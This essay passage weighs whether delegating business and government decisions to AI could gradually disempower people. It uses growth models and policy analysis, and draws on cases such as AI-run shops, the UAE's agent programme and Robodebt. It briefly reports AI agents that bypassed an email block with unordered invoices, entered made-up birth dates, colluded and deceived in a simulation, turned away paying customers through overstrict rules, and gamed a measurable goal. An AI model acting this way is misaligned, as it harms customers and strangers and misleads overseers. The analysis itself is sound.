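Here β is the weight of human work, and ω measures how easily AI can replace it. If ω is negative, AI is useful only together with people, so as AI becomes plentiful, human work becomes the scarce input and AI's share of income falls towards zero. If ω is positive, AI can do every essential task alone, and human work's share falls towards zero instead. People would then have to live on what they own or what the state gives them. Ownership is much less equal than income. On a scale from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything), American incomes before redistribution score 0.42, wealth 0.75, and publicly traded shares above 0.9.

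The argument also depends on whether explicit control, such as voting, disappears along with the implicit control people have because institutions need their labour. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue instead of taxes and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Pensioners do little paid work, yet they vote, own property and receive incomes by law. People can evidently keep explicit control for a long time after institutions stop needing their labour. However, pensioners live among workers whom the state still needs, and no society has yet done without such workers.

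The paper is right that failures can spread from one part of society to another. Companies lobby governments, and a remedy in one place can create a weakness in another. For example, if a state pays everyone an income out of taxes on AI, its citizens depend on a state that no longer depends on them. But a government that still answers to voters can use the same connections to correct the economy, and the paper doesn't establish which effect would be stronger.

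The last step of the argument seems the weakest. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as losing influence and permanently losing any realistic way to restore it. A society that depends on AI, or delegates to it for a decade, doesn't meet that definition. The first five claims describe pressures that could reduce human influence, but they don't show that people would be unable to regain it. Kulveit and colleagues answer that people would have to recover using the same institutions that had already decayed. That is plausible, but their paper lists the tipping points beyond which this would happen among its open research questions. Outside events might also interrupt the process. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, notes that one related model rules out external disruptions other than limited resources.

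### How fast would delegation spread?

All these accounts need delegation to spread, and a small model shows how quickly competition could spread it. Suppose that some banks let AI lend without supervision, while others keep people in charge. The unsupervised banks grow faster by s a year. If they start with a share x₀ of the market, their share x after t years satisfies

x / (1 − x) = x₀ / (1 − x₀) × e^(st)

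In other words, the ratio between the two groups' shares grows exponentially. If the unsupervised banks start with 1% of the market, the ratio must rise from 1/99 to 1 before they have half of it, which takes

t = ln 99 / s ≈ 4.6 / s

With a growth advantage, s, of 5% a year, banks that use unsupervised AI would take about 92 years to go from 1% of the market to half. With an advantage of 50%, they would take about nine years. Going from half to 99% takes the same time. If unsupervised AI loses money, s is negative and these banks shrink. Results from AI-run businesses therefore matter, because they can help show whether s is positive.

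The growth advantage will probably not stay constant. If it starts at zero and rises by five percentage points a year, the unsupervised banks reach half the market in under 14 years. Catalini and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect such a rise. Automating a task keeps getting cheaper as computing power and knowledge accumulate, but checking the result takes human time, which doesn't get cheaper in the same way. At some point a firm can earn more by using AI that nobody has checked. They also warn against using a second AI to check the first, since it may miss the same errors.

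But s measures only what a firm gains by removing its supervisors, which may be much less than what it gains from AI. A bank whose loan officers use AI already gets much of the benefit. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI acting alone. As long as a loan officer with an AI assistant prevents losses greater than the officer's salary plus the cost of the delay, s is negative.

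Evidence on ordinary firms suggests that markets reward efficiency slowly. Dosi, Moschella and Tamagni (2015), in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth across US and Europe*, found only a weak relationship between productivity and growth among manufacturers in each of France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. The relationship was stronger among small and medium-sized firms, and changes in a firm's relative productivity mattered more than its level. Secchi (2010), in *Corporate performances and market selection. Some comparative evidence*, similarly found that more efficient French and Italian industrial firms stayed more profitable but hardly grew faster, if at all. Even a large advantage in productivity could therefore give a small s, and banks with human loan officers might survive for decades.

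This counts against the idea that automated firms would quickly drive the others out of business, which both Critch and Kulveit et al. partly rely on. It counts less against delegation, because firms can also copy one another without any of them going bankrupt. If unsupervised banks stay more profitable for years, as efficient firms did in Secchi's data, managers of the other banks will notice and may dismiss their own loan officers. The same equation can describe copying if s stands for how fast managers switch. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) treats this speed, and how quickly users and developers replace unsuccessful AI systems, as crucial for predicting the outcome. Software spreads faster than factories, so data on manufacturers may well understate the speed of switching.

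### Liability, tax and regulation

Governments can change s because part of the advantage of dropping supervision comes from laws and taxes. As an illustration, suppose a bank grows eight percentage points faster a year without loan officers, but the AI's mistakes reduce that gain by three points, so s is 5%. With a stronger AI, the gain is 28 points and mistakes still reduce it by three, so s is 25%. The table shows the effect of two policies in both cases.

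| Policy | Time from 1% to half the market, weaker AI | Time from 1% to half the market, stronger AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92 years | 18 years |
| Tax on unsupervised lending (costs 3 points) | 230 years | 21 years |
| Liability for harm to customers (costs 6 points) | Never | 24 years |
| Both | Never | 29 years |

A policy might stop people from delegating decisions to AI while the advantage of doing so is small, but the same policy would only delay delegation by some years once the advantage is large. To keep preventing it, a government would have to tighten the policy as AI improved. Kulveit and colleagues expect this to be difficult, because the more value a restriction sacrifices, the more firms gain by evading it. They regard limits on AI's influence mostly as stopgaps.

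Liability makes a bank pay for harm that would otherwise fall on others. If an unsupervised AI agent lends $20,000 to someone who plainly can't repay it, the borrower suffers much of the damage. A bank that has to compensate such borrowers may find it cheaper to keep its loan officers. If the AI makes few mistakes, the same rule costs the bank little, so liability discourages delegation mainly where delegation does harm. Liability works poorly against rare disasters, because a bank can't pay for damage that exceeds its assets. Catalini and colleagues want liability rules that make firms bear these extreme risks too, and expect a market to develop for insuring the work of AI agents.

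Growiec and colleagues survey proposals to tax computing power, robots and tokens, chiefly as ways to share out the gains from AI. Such taxes might do little to keep people supervising AI, because a bank that keeps its loan officers still pays the taxes if those officers use AI. A government that wanted to favour supervision could instead cut payroll taxes on supervisors, or use taxes on AI revenue to subsidise human work in important sectors, as Kulveit and colleagues suggest.

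A regulator could require a person to approve each loan, which would bring s close to zero if banks obeyed. But a bank could comply on paper by having an officer approve whatever the AI decides. A regulator's authority also ends at the border. In *Ascended Economy?*, Alexander imagines an automated ride-hailing service that takes payment in bitcoin and pays anyone who will run its software. A government could arrest the programmer, but it would have trouble closing the service.

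### Why more competitors make restraint harder

If every bank would prefer that all banks keep their loan officers, the banks could agree to keep them. The agreement would fail if a member gained enough by breaking it. In the growth model, a bank that breaks it gains more when its rivals hold more of the market. With two equal banks and an s of 50%, a bank that secretly drops supervision raises its market share from 50% to 62% in a year, a gain of about a quarter. With 20 equal banks, the cheating bank's share rises from 5% to 8%, a gain of about 60%. If s is 5%, the share of a cheating bank among the 20 reaches only 5.2%, which is hardly worth the risk of discovery.

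With more members, it is also more likely that somebody cheats. If each bank has a 95% chance of keeping its word for a year, independently of the others, there is a 77% chance that all of them do in a group of five, but only an 8% chance in a group of 50.

Economists have studied the same problem among firms that try to keep prices high. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, put the number of competitors first in their list of relevant factors. In the textbook case, n equal firms share a profit each year, and a firm that undercuts the others takes the whole profit once, after which cooperation ends for good. Let δ be how much a firm values a dollar next year compared with a dollar now. Cooperation pays only if

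δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

so two firms must value next year's dollar at 50 cents or more, and 20 firms at 95 cents or more. The record of actual price-fixing is mixed, however, and some cartels have formed in markets with many firms. A bank that drops supervision also can't take the whole market in a year, which makes an agreement on supervision easier to keep than an agreement on prices.

The harm from delegation may also fall on everyone, for example if similar AI systems at every bank misjudge the same risk. A bank with 5% of the market has little reason to limit its own delegation for the sake of the other 95%. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, models a similar problem for individual users, who save effort by trusting AI while shared standards of knowledge decline. Hila draws on the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that the larger a group is, the more its members gain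 by leaving the effort to others, so large groups need some form of compulsion. Elinor Ostrom replied with evidence that people who deal with each other repeatedly, and can talk, often cooperate far better than Olson's theory predicts. Firms that compete through fast, secret software may find it hard to meet these conditions.

AI might increase the number of competitors. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of firms that combine people and AI, finds that firms might shrink at first, because each human manager can do more with AI agents. If many small firms replace a few large ones, an agreement among competitors has to include more firms.

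Governments, unlike firms, can force others to slow down, and there are far fewer powerful governments than firms. Carl Shulman, who also took part in the debate with Critch, pointed out in 2021 that the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced over $40 trillion of a world output of over $130 trillion, and China over $14 trillion. He argued that these few powers could force a slowdown, accept the losses and still stay ahead of everyone else, and that honest AI advisers would warn them if they would otherwise be destroyed. The countries Critch describes, which loosen their rules to attract business, would then matter only if the great powers let them. Shulman added that this could change if AI enabled small firms and countries to match the great powers before those powers could stop them. That worry is reasonable because open-weight models are only a short time behind those of the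 leading developers, although a small country with a free copy of a good model still has very few chips to run it on.

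## Could AI agents run the economy?

By December 2026 the best AI agents could do many paid jobs to a professional standard, but those that ran whole businesses mostly lost money. For now, firms with no human managers would therefore shrink under competition. That could change quickly. Agents could also take over much of an economy's work and many of its decisions without running whole firms.

### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

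The newest evidence comes from Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*. Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up, tests AI agents by giving them real businesses to run. In this test, three frontier models started five businesses each and chose what to sell. They had $1,000 per business and 77 hours. All 15 lost money, $2,742 in total.

In *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), each business had a bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, a website and an email address, and its agent could start other agents to help. The rules banned unsolicited messages to potential customers. They also required easy refunds, delivery within 24 hours, and a product that people couldn't get just by asking a chatbot.

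| Model | Sales | Revenue | Loss of each business | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0 | $0 | $18, $30, $64, $81, $254 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 11 | $698 | $95, $104, $134, $177, $503 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 1 | $128 | $130, $265, $273, $303, $311 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first by doing very little. It spent $65 per business on advertising, declined to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf, and read the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers. Ranking by profit favours this kind of caution, and an agent that did nothing would have come first because all the others lost money.

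Only Claude Fable 5.2 sold steadily. It spent about $1,711 (its revenue plus its losses) and earned back 41 cents of every dollar. Its energy reports for building permits earned back more, about 70 cents. All its customers came through Google Ads, and 1.7% of the people who clicked bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, the same advertising would have brought in about $1,640 and cut the average loss from $203 to about $14, before the cost of filling the extra orders. Eleven sales are too few to measure the rate precisely, but breaking even was not out of reach for Fable.

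These losses leave out the cost of running the models, which Andon Labs did not publish. In a similar experiment, Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents with $300 each spent a total of about $360 on real purchases in 72 hours, while running the AI cost about $2,800, or $400 per agent. Andon Labs tested different models, so its costs may not have been the same. If they were also about $400 per agent, including them would more than double the average loss of all three models.

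Bottleneck Labs gave its agents fewer rules and told them to make as much money as they could. The agents sent 2,797 emails and earned nothing from customers. When email providers blocked Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, it got around the block by having a payment company deliver 50 invoices, totalling $12,350, to strangers for work they had not ordered. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices. Andon Labs' agents were more scrupulous on the whole, though Gemini 4 Neon twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms.

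A 77-hour test can't show whether a business would have become profitable. New firms often lose money for months while they pay for advertising, and repeat orders and recommendations come later. The test began on the Monday after Thanksgiving, one of the busiest days of the year for online shopping, which may have distorted demand and advertising prices. Andon Labs' ranking includes no people, so it doesn't show whether a person with $1,000, three days and the same rules would have made a profit. The test was also too short to reveal the mistakes that build up when an agent manages staff, stock and a lease for half a year.

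### A vending machine, a shop and a café

Andon Labs has also run longer experiments, and the simplest eventually became profitable. In 2025 it worked with Anthropic on a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a fridge, some baskets and an iPad. Anthropic says the agent had to keep the shop stocked, set prices and avoid bankruptcy. The first version, which used Claude Sonnet 3.7, lost money. Staff talked it into selling them tungsten cubes well below cost.

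Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that newer models and better tools largely ended loss-making weeks. One of the most useful changes was requiring the agent to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. Adding an AI chief executive helped much less. It approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic attributes this to both agents running on the same underlying model and having the same blind spots, which fits the warning from Catalini and colleagues about using one AI to check another.

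The agents still needed a lot of help. People made the purchases, delivered the goods and stocked the shelves. They also stopped the agents from signing a contract for future onion deliveries that would have broken American law, and from hiring a guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Wall Street Journal reporters testing the system got it to give away its whole stock. In June 2026, however, Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that he didn't think humans could do much better at running the machine.

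An office vending machine has regular customers and no rent or sales staff to pay for. In April 2026 Andon Labs opened an ordinary shop, Andon Market, in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district. To run it, the company gave a Claude-based agent called Luna $100,000, a company credit card and a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Luna hired contractors and two full-time workers, whom Andon Labs formally employs. In May, Luna estimated monthly costs of about $14,300 and revenue of $6,000 to $8,000.

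Sales turned out lower than that. After five months the shop had taken in about $20,000, roughly as much as Andon Labs owed Anthropic for running the AI, and just over $60,000 of the budget was left, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). The real loss may well be larger than the fall in the budget, because Andon Labs presumably paid some of the bills from other funds. Five months of rent and AI would cost $57,500, which would leave almost nothing for wages and stock out of the roughly $60,000 the shop seems to have spent.

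Luna made some simple mistakes. It charged $48 for a book that normally sells for $25. It approved every request for time off, including some that left the shop with no staff and forced it to close, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, which cites a New York Times report. Luna also posted an employee's salary in a public channel. It eventually dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but somebody had to remind it of its own written policy, according to Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*. Andon Labs had to step in several times because Luna didn't reliably follow labour law.

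It is therefore doubtful that Luna fully ran the shop. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a clerk who told IEEE Spectrum, "It's almost like I'm running the store". The clerk sometimes ignored Luna's instructions, for example when following them would have left the sales floor unattended. The shop is nominally close to fully autonomous, but its employees supplied much of the judgement.

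Andon Labs' café in Stockholm shows what can happen when an agent succeeds at the wrong task. Its manager, an AI agent called Mona, found during the summer that unsold pastries were going to waste, so it stopped ordering fresh food. Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026) reports that in November the display was empty apart from wrapped chocolate balls, and that groups of lunchtime customers asked for food and left. A newer OpenAI model had taken over by then, but it hadn't restored the pastries. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that the AI often cost at least as much as the café took in. This is a small case of what Christiano feared about goals that are easy to measure, because the café's records include every pastry that staff throw away but not the customers who leave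 without buying anything.

### Why agents do paid tasks better than they run firms

Results on individual jobs look very different. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, the same model that lost money in all five of its businesses a few weeks later.

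In a freelance project, a client has already noticed a need, described it and agreed to pay. An agent that starts a business has to find the need itself, and many seem to fail at this. Bottleneck Labs' seven agents wrote software, built websites and ran advertisements, but attracted only 11 genuine visitors in total.

A firm also has to get many things right in a row, whereas in the Remote Labor Index a failed project doesn't affect the next one. If a new product needs ten steps, and an agent does each well enough 90% of the time, all ten go right only 35% of the time (0.9^10). This exaggerates the problem, because an agent can correct some of its errors, but it can also fail to notice them, as Mona apparently did.

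A firm can do good work and still fail, because its customers can go elsewhere. Luna bought much of its stock from Amazon, where its customers could have bought the same goods for less. Even competent people often fail at running a business. About a fifth of new American businesses close within a year, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

An established company already has customers, suppliers and procedures, and its managers can brief an agent as they would a freelancer. The Remote Labor Index is therefore a better guide than Andon Market to how much work such companies could hand over. Together, the two suggest that agents will take over large parts of existing firms well before they can found successful ones. At a 41% success rate, though, someone who can tell good work from bad still has to find and repair the other 59% of projects.

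The failures of 2026 may not last long. *Andon Labs lance Pion*, a French report on the company's new platform for autonomous businesses, says that every model failed at running Andon Labs' simulated vending business in late 2024. Claude Opus 4 beat the human reference score in May 2025, and by the end of that year the best models were running a real vending machine at a profit. If AI-run shops improved at the same pace, they would become profitable in 2027, but rent, wages and strangers make a shop much harder to run than a vending machine.

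### What software already decides

Software makes many economic decisions without a person approving each one. In share trading, people usually set the strategy and limits, and programs choose the timing, size and price of each order. By common estimates, algorithms account for well over half of American trading volume, though definitions vary and there is no official count. These programs act too fast for anyone to intervene. In 2012 a faulty program at Knight Capital, an American broker, lost the company over $400 million in about 45 minutes.

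Airlines, hotels and online shops use software to set prices that change during the day. Logistics companies use similar programs to forecast demand, reorder stock, choose which warehouse will ship a parcel and plan the driver's route. I know of no good figure for the share of prices that software sets or the share of deliveries it plans.

Automated pricing can harm customers even if nobody intends it. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both had adopted the software. AI agents may learn to do something similar. *Andon Labs lance Pion* mentions that collusion and deception appeared in a competitive version of the simulated vending business, starting with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic took this into account when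 it trained Opus 4.8, which was less deceptive.

Most trading, pricing and logistics software works within a narrow task that people defined. Airline pricing software, for example, sets the price of a flight but does not decide whether the airline should fly the route. Agents such as Luna are less reliable, but they make both kinds of decision.

### How work and spending tie production to people

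Wages make up about 60% of American output and household spending about 70%, so firms depend on people both as workers and as customers. Much of the same money is counted in both figures, since most households pay for what they buy out of wages.

If AI does the work, the share of income paid as wages falls, and that income goes instead to whoever owns the AI, the chips, the land and the companies. Somebody still receives the income from everything that firms sell, and the new recipients can spend or invest it, though they would buy different kinds of things than wage earners do. Automation therefore would not stop itself by leaving nobody able to afford the products, as people often object.

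A simple calculation shows how far household spending might fall. Suppose that people spend 90% of what they earn from work and 40% of what they earn from property. With a wage share of 60%, household spending is

0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 40% = 70%

of output. If the wage share falls to 30%, household spending falls to 55%, and if wages disappear, it falls to 40%. The rest of the output would consist mainly of investment, such as power stations, chip factories and robots. The two spending rates are invented, and the example leaves out taxes and government spending.

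This also helps explain who would pay to set up companies that mostly serve one another, a problem that Alexander could not solve in *Ascended Economy?*. Investors who reinvest nearly all of their income would pay. Each may intend to spend the money eventually, but in the meantime their companies build mines and machines for other companies. Production can therefore move away from what most people need even if every AI does what it is told.

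Not everyone agrees that wages would fall that far. The economist Noah Smith argued in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024) that people could keep well-paid work even if AI were better at everything, because computing power is limited. A chip that designs medicines can't also do a company's bookkeeping, so it may be more profitable to leave the bookkeeping to a person. This principle, called comparative advantage, implies that people will have useful work, but not that they will earn enough to live on. If an AI can do an hour of bookkeeping for $2 of computing power, no employer will pay a person much more than $2 for it. Smith's argument depends on computing power staying scarce enough to keep the price of AI work high.

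### Relative and absolute disempowerment

A smaller share of a much larger economy can still be more than people have now. In the calculation above, if wages disappeared while output grew tenfold, households together would spend nearly six times as much as before. They could be far richer yet have much less influence over what the economy does.

Relative disempowerment means people get richer while the share of decisions they make shrinks. Suppose people decide how to use $90 of every $100 an economy produces, and AI agents decide the other $10. If the part people control grows by 5% a year and the part agents control grows by 30%, then after 20 years people control $239 and agents control $1,900. People have more than two and a half times as much as before, but their share of the decisions has fallen from 90% to 11%.

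Absolute disempowerment means people can no longer afford what they need. This could happen if machines compete with people for scarce resources. For example, a farmer might earn $1,000 a year from a field of wheat, while a data-centre company offers $5,000 a year to cover it with solar panels. The farmer would keep growing wheat only if its price rose enough to match that offer. People who own land or shares in the data centre could afford the higher price, but people who depend on falling wages could not. Smith concedes that competition for energy could make people poorer in this way, and suggests that governments could reserve some energy for human use.

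Relative disempowerment seems much more likely than absolute disempowerment, because it requires only that agents control the fastest-growing part of the economy. Absolute disempowerment also requires that resources run short and that governments let people go without what they need. But relative disempowerment could lead to absolute disempowerment, because people who make only a tenth of the decisions might be unable to get the protection they would need.

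### Could people live on their capital?

If income moves from workers to owners, people could in principle stay in control as owners. No country currently lets an AI system own property, so the profits of an automated company belong to people or institutions such as states and foundations, perhaps through several other companies.

Beren Millidge argues in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2025) that owning capital would not protect people. The essay compares human owners to European aristocrats at the start of the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the land, then the most important form of capital, but new wealth and power went largely to people who understood factories and railways. Millidge expects human owners in an AI economy to lose out in the same way, because they would understand too little to invest well or to direct what they own.

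Small differences in returns would be enough. Suppose total capital grows by 20% a year, but the savings of people who invest badly grow by 15%. After 30 years their savings are 66 times as large, but their share of all capital has fallen by 72%. Many of the aristocrats likewise stayed rich while others overtook them.

Tom Davidson, who studies the effects of advanced AI at the research organisation Forethought, replies that people's own AI systems could invest for them. An aristocrat who didn't understand railways had to learn about them or trust a banker, but the owner of an intent-aligned AI could hand it the money and get the same returns as anyone else. If so, human owners wouldn't fall behind through ignorance. Spending some of the returns wouldn't hurt them much either, judging by Christiano's comparison of generous and thrifty owners.

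Davidson's reply seems right about the returns if people have equally good AI, but they may not know whether they do. In April 2026 Anthropic let Claude agents buy and sell goods for 69 of its staff, in 186 deals worth about $4,000. According to *Andon Labs lance Pion*, Anthropic ran four versions of the market and found marked differences in performance, but participants couldn't detect the gap in prices. A person with a slightly worse AI investor might fall behind for decades without noticing.

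Good advice also doesn't help people who can't buy the best investments. OpenAI and Anthropic both reached valuations of hundreds of billions of dollars as private companies, while American law largely reserved direct investment in such companies for institutions, wealthy individuals and the companies' own staff. If the most profitable AI firms stay private, an ordinary saver's AI will have to choose other investments.

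The bigger difficulty is that most people have little to invest. The bottom half of American households owns about 2.5% of the country's household wealth, according to the Federal Reserve. To live on $40,000 a year without touching the principal, a person needs $800,000 at a return of 5%, or $200,000 at 20%. Someone with $5,000 would get only $1,000 a year even at 20%. Davidson explains how people who own capital could keep it, but everyone else would still need wages or state support.

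Property rights are less secure than either side's calculations assume. The British aristocracy declined partly because it invested badly and partly because Parliament taxed inheritances, at a top rate that rose from 8% in 1894 to 80% after the Second World War. Governments might see owners who no longer contribute any work or expertise as an easy source of revenue. Taxing them could benefit people without capital, if the state passed the money on to them. But ownership protects people only as long as the courts and tax authorities uphold it.

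Even owners whose property is secure might decide very little. A person whose AI chooses every investment, in companies whose AI managers make every decision, receives an income and can give new instructions, but is otherwise like the bank's board that stopped reviewing loans. Millidge is therefore more convincing about decisions than about income. Capital could keep its owners comfortable and able to intervene, but it wouldn't by itself give them a reason to intervene or enough understanding to know when they should.

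## Could AI agents run the administration of a state?

In April 2026 the United Arab Emirates set out to move half of its federal sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years. It had launched several by December, but officials' descriptions suggest that the agents mostly help staff do their jobs. No state had yet handed most of its administration to AI. If one did, its ministers might be in the same position as the owners of an automated company.

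### The Emirati programme

Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the country's prime minister and ruler of Dubai, announced the target on 23 April. WAM's *Under directives of UAE President and in world first* (2026), a report by the state news agency, says the purpose is "autonomous execution and decision-making". The government will assess ministers and heads of agencies partly on how quickly they adopt the technology. Ministries don't compete for customers as banks do, but this assessment puts them under the same pressure to delegate. It also gives ministers little reason to report that an agent is doing a job badly.

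The first four agents followed in May. According to The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, one supports government procurement teams, another checks data for tax audits, and a third finds information for customer-service staff. The fourth, for technical support, manages IT services and helps technicians fix faults, so it may do the most on its own.

In September the UAE cabinet got an AI adviser made up of 32 specialised assistants. They analyse proposed policies and laws, compare them with past decisions and monitor how officials carry decisions out. The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026) adds that the adviser gives ministers a final recommendation on every subject. At the same meeting, the cabinet approved an AI-supported system for issuing decisions, which Khaleej Times' *UAE launches 32 AI Cabinet advisers to support government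 decision-making* (2026) says will prevent interruptions to work. The system could just prepare papers for signature faster, or it could issue routine decisions before any minister has read them.

On 25 November the cabinet approved a strategy for the whole programme and a shared platform, FedAI, on which federal bodies can build and run agents. Two days later the government named the first 17 companies and organisations to join the platform (Gokulan, 2026, *UAE's next AI leap*).

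| Part of the programme | Status at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Half of federal sectors, services and operations | Target for April 2028 |
| Agents for procurement, tax audit, customer service and technical support | Launched in May |
| Training 80,000 federal employees to use AI agents | Programme launched in May, still a target in November |
| Cabinet adviser with 32 assistants | In use since September |
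| FedAI platform | Approved, with 17 partners |
| Mira, an assistant through which the public will use government services | Planned for March 2027 |

WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) lists the strategy's other targets, which are to cut the time that government operations take by at least half and to improve the quality and accuracy of the work by 90%. The second target might mean removing nine errors out of ten, since accuracy can't rise by 90% if the work is already mostly correct. But the government would then have to know how many errors it makes now, and the announcement doesn't include that baseline or any results from the four agents.

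### Half of what?

The wording of the main target has also changed. In May, protocol.dubai.ae's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI* (2026) described agents "making decisions independently". By November, the target had become a transition to models "supported by" AI agents. The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026) calls the technology "assistive AI", though that may just be a different translation from Arabic. Under the new wording, the government could reach 50% even if officials only asked AI agents for advice and still made every decision themselves.

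The percentage also depends on what the government counts. It offers 1,633 digital services, which handled over 308 million transactions in a year. Half of the services is about 817, which could include hundreds that hardly anyone uses, while half of the transactions might come from a few dozen popular ones, such as permit renewals. Neither count gives more weight to important decisions, so the government could meet its target by automating renewals while people still decided every deportation and large contract.

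In Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer at Reem Finance, said the 50% target was achievable if it meant services that AI assists, especially simple ones with many users. He thought that trust and accountability would still hold back autonomous decisions in complex areas. Manish Ranjan of the research firm IDC expected redesigning procedures to take years and to be harder than providing the computing power. Ranjan wanted governments to settle in advance which decisions AI may make alone, which need a person's review and which people must make themselves, and such rules would be a better guide to who runs the state than any percentage.

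Officials say people remain in charge. Sheikh Mohammed said in May that "our teams are leading this national transformation". In WAM's *Emirati experts* (2026), participants in a government AI programme say the cabinet adviser won't replace ministers' judgement or accountability. These are statements of intent, and people can lead the introduction of a system that later makes decisions without them.

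### Albania's virtual minister

Albania seemed to go further in September 2025, when Prime Minister Edi Rama announced an AI minister called Diella. According to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*, he promised that Diella would award all public contracts and make them entirely free of corruption. The government gave no details of how people would supervise it. MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* later noted that procurement would not be left to Diella alone.

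Diella began as an assistant on e-Albania, the state's website for public services, and this was still its main job in November 2026. Citizens tell it what document they need, and it finds the right service and helps them complete the steps. *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* gives the government's own figure of about 20,000 interactions a day. The same report describes transforming public procurement as a task still ahead of Diella.

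Diella isn't legally a minister. Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to annul the decrees that had made Rama responsible for setting up a virtual minister. The court rejected the request in October 2026, mainly because it could not review decrees of this kind and the members had no standing to bring a dispute over powers. According to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026), the court called Diella a platform with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently. It added that AI can't take over powers that the law gives to officials, and that the official who holds a power remains responsible for how AI exercises it. Two dissenting judges would have struck the provisions down, according to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026).

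Rama has since taken much the same position as the court. He told the United Nations in September 2026 that no machine has democratic legitimacy, and that every decision affecting the public needs a named person who can be called to answer for it, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026). The actress whose face and voice Diella uses sued the government and Rama for compensation, as Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026) reports. Keeping a person legally responsible means that somebody can be sued or dismissed over a decision, but that person may not have understood it.

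### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows the risk of automating government decisions and removing the checks on them. The government used it between 2015 and 2019 to find people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. The scheme divided each person's yearly income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported.

Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. Their income averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the whole year, including the 13 fortnights in which they earned nothing. Unless they could produce old payslips, the system treated them as having hidden income and owing money. Staff had previously looked into about 20,000 such cases a year, but at its height the system sent about 20,000 letters a week.

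The method had no basis in law. A tribunal member ruled against it in 2017, but the department did not appeal and kept using it until November 2019, when the government conceded a case in the Federal Court. In 2020 the government agreed to repay A$721 million it had collected through 470,000 debts. A royal commission reported in 2023 that government lawyers had warned against averaging before the scheme began.

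Robodebt used simple arithmetic that people had chosen, so it isn't evidence that AI agents would make the same mistake. A good agent might notice that a yearly average is a poor guide to income in a particular fortnight. But senior officials had been told of the problem and carried on because the scheme promised large savings. A more capable system wouldn't have fixed that decision. The courts eventually stopped Robodebt, but it took four years.

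### How officials could lose control and keep their titles

Most obviously, an AI system could make more decisions than anyone can review, though this depends partly on how much the state spends on reviewing them. If agents handled half of the UAE's 308 million yearly transactions, about 1,400 full-time officials could look at each one for a minute. Ten minutes each would take about 14,000 officials, over a sixth of the 80,000 whom the government plans to train. A state could afford that, but it would lose much of the saving from using agents. It would probably review a sample instead, which works well for common errors but can miss rare, serious ones.

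Officials may also come to follow nearly all of an AI's advice. Suppose a minister has to answer yes or no to many proposals. The AI adviser is right 98% of the time, the minister alone would be right 90% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on 11.6% of proposals, and the AI will be right in 84% of those cases (0.98 × 0.10 / 0.116). A sensible minister with no other information should therefore follow the AI even when it seems wrong. The minister also has a personal reason to defer, because a minister who overrules the AI and turns out to be wrong will get the blame. But a minister who always defers has no influence on the outcome.

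Ministers have always followed most of their civil servants' advice, so following most of an AI's advice wouldn't prove that they had lost control. But ministers can question several civil servants who disagree with one another, whereas 32 AI assistants running on the same model may all make the same mistake, as the AI shop manager and the AI chief executive did in Anthropic's experiment. It is also unclear whether the advice would serve the minister or the state as a whole, which matters most when their interests differ.

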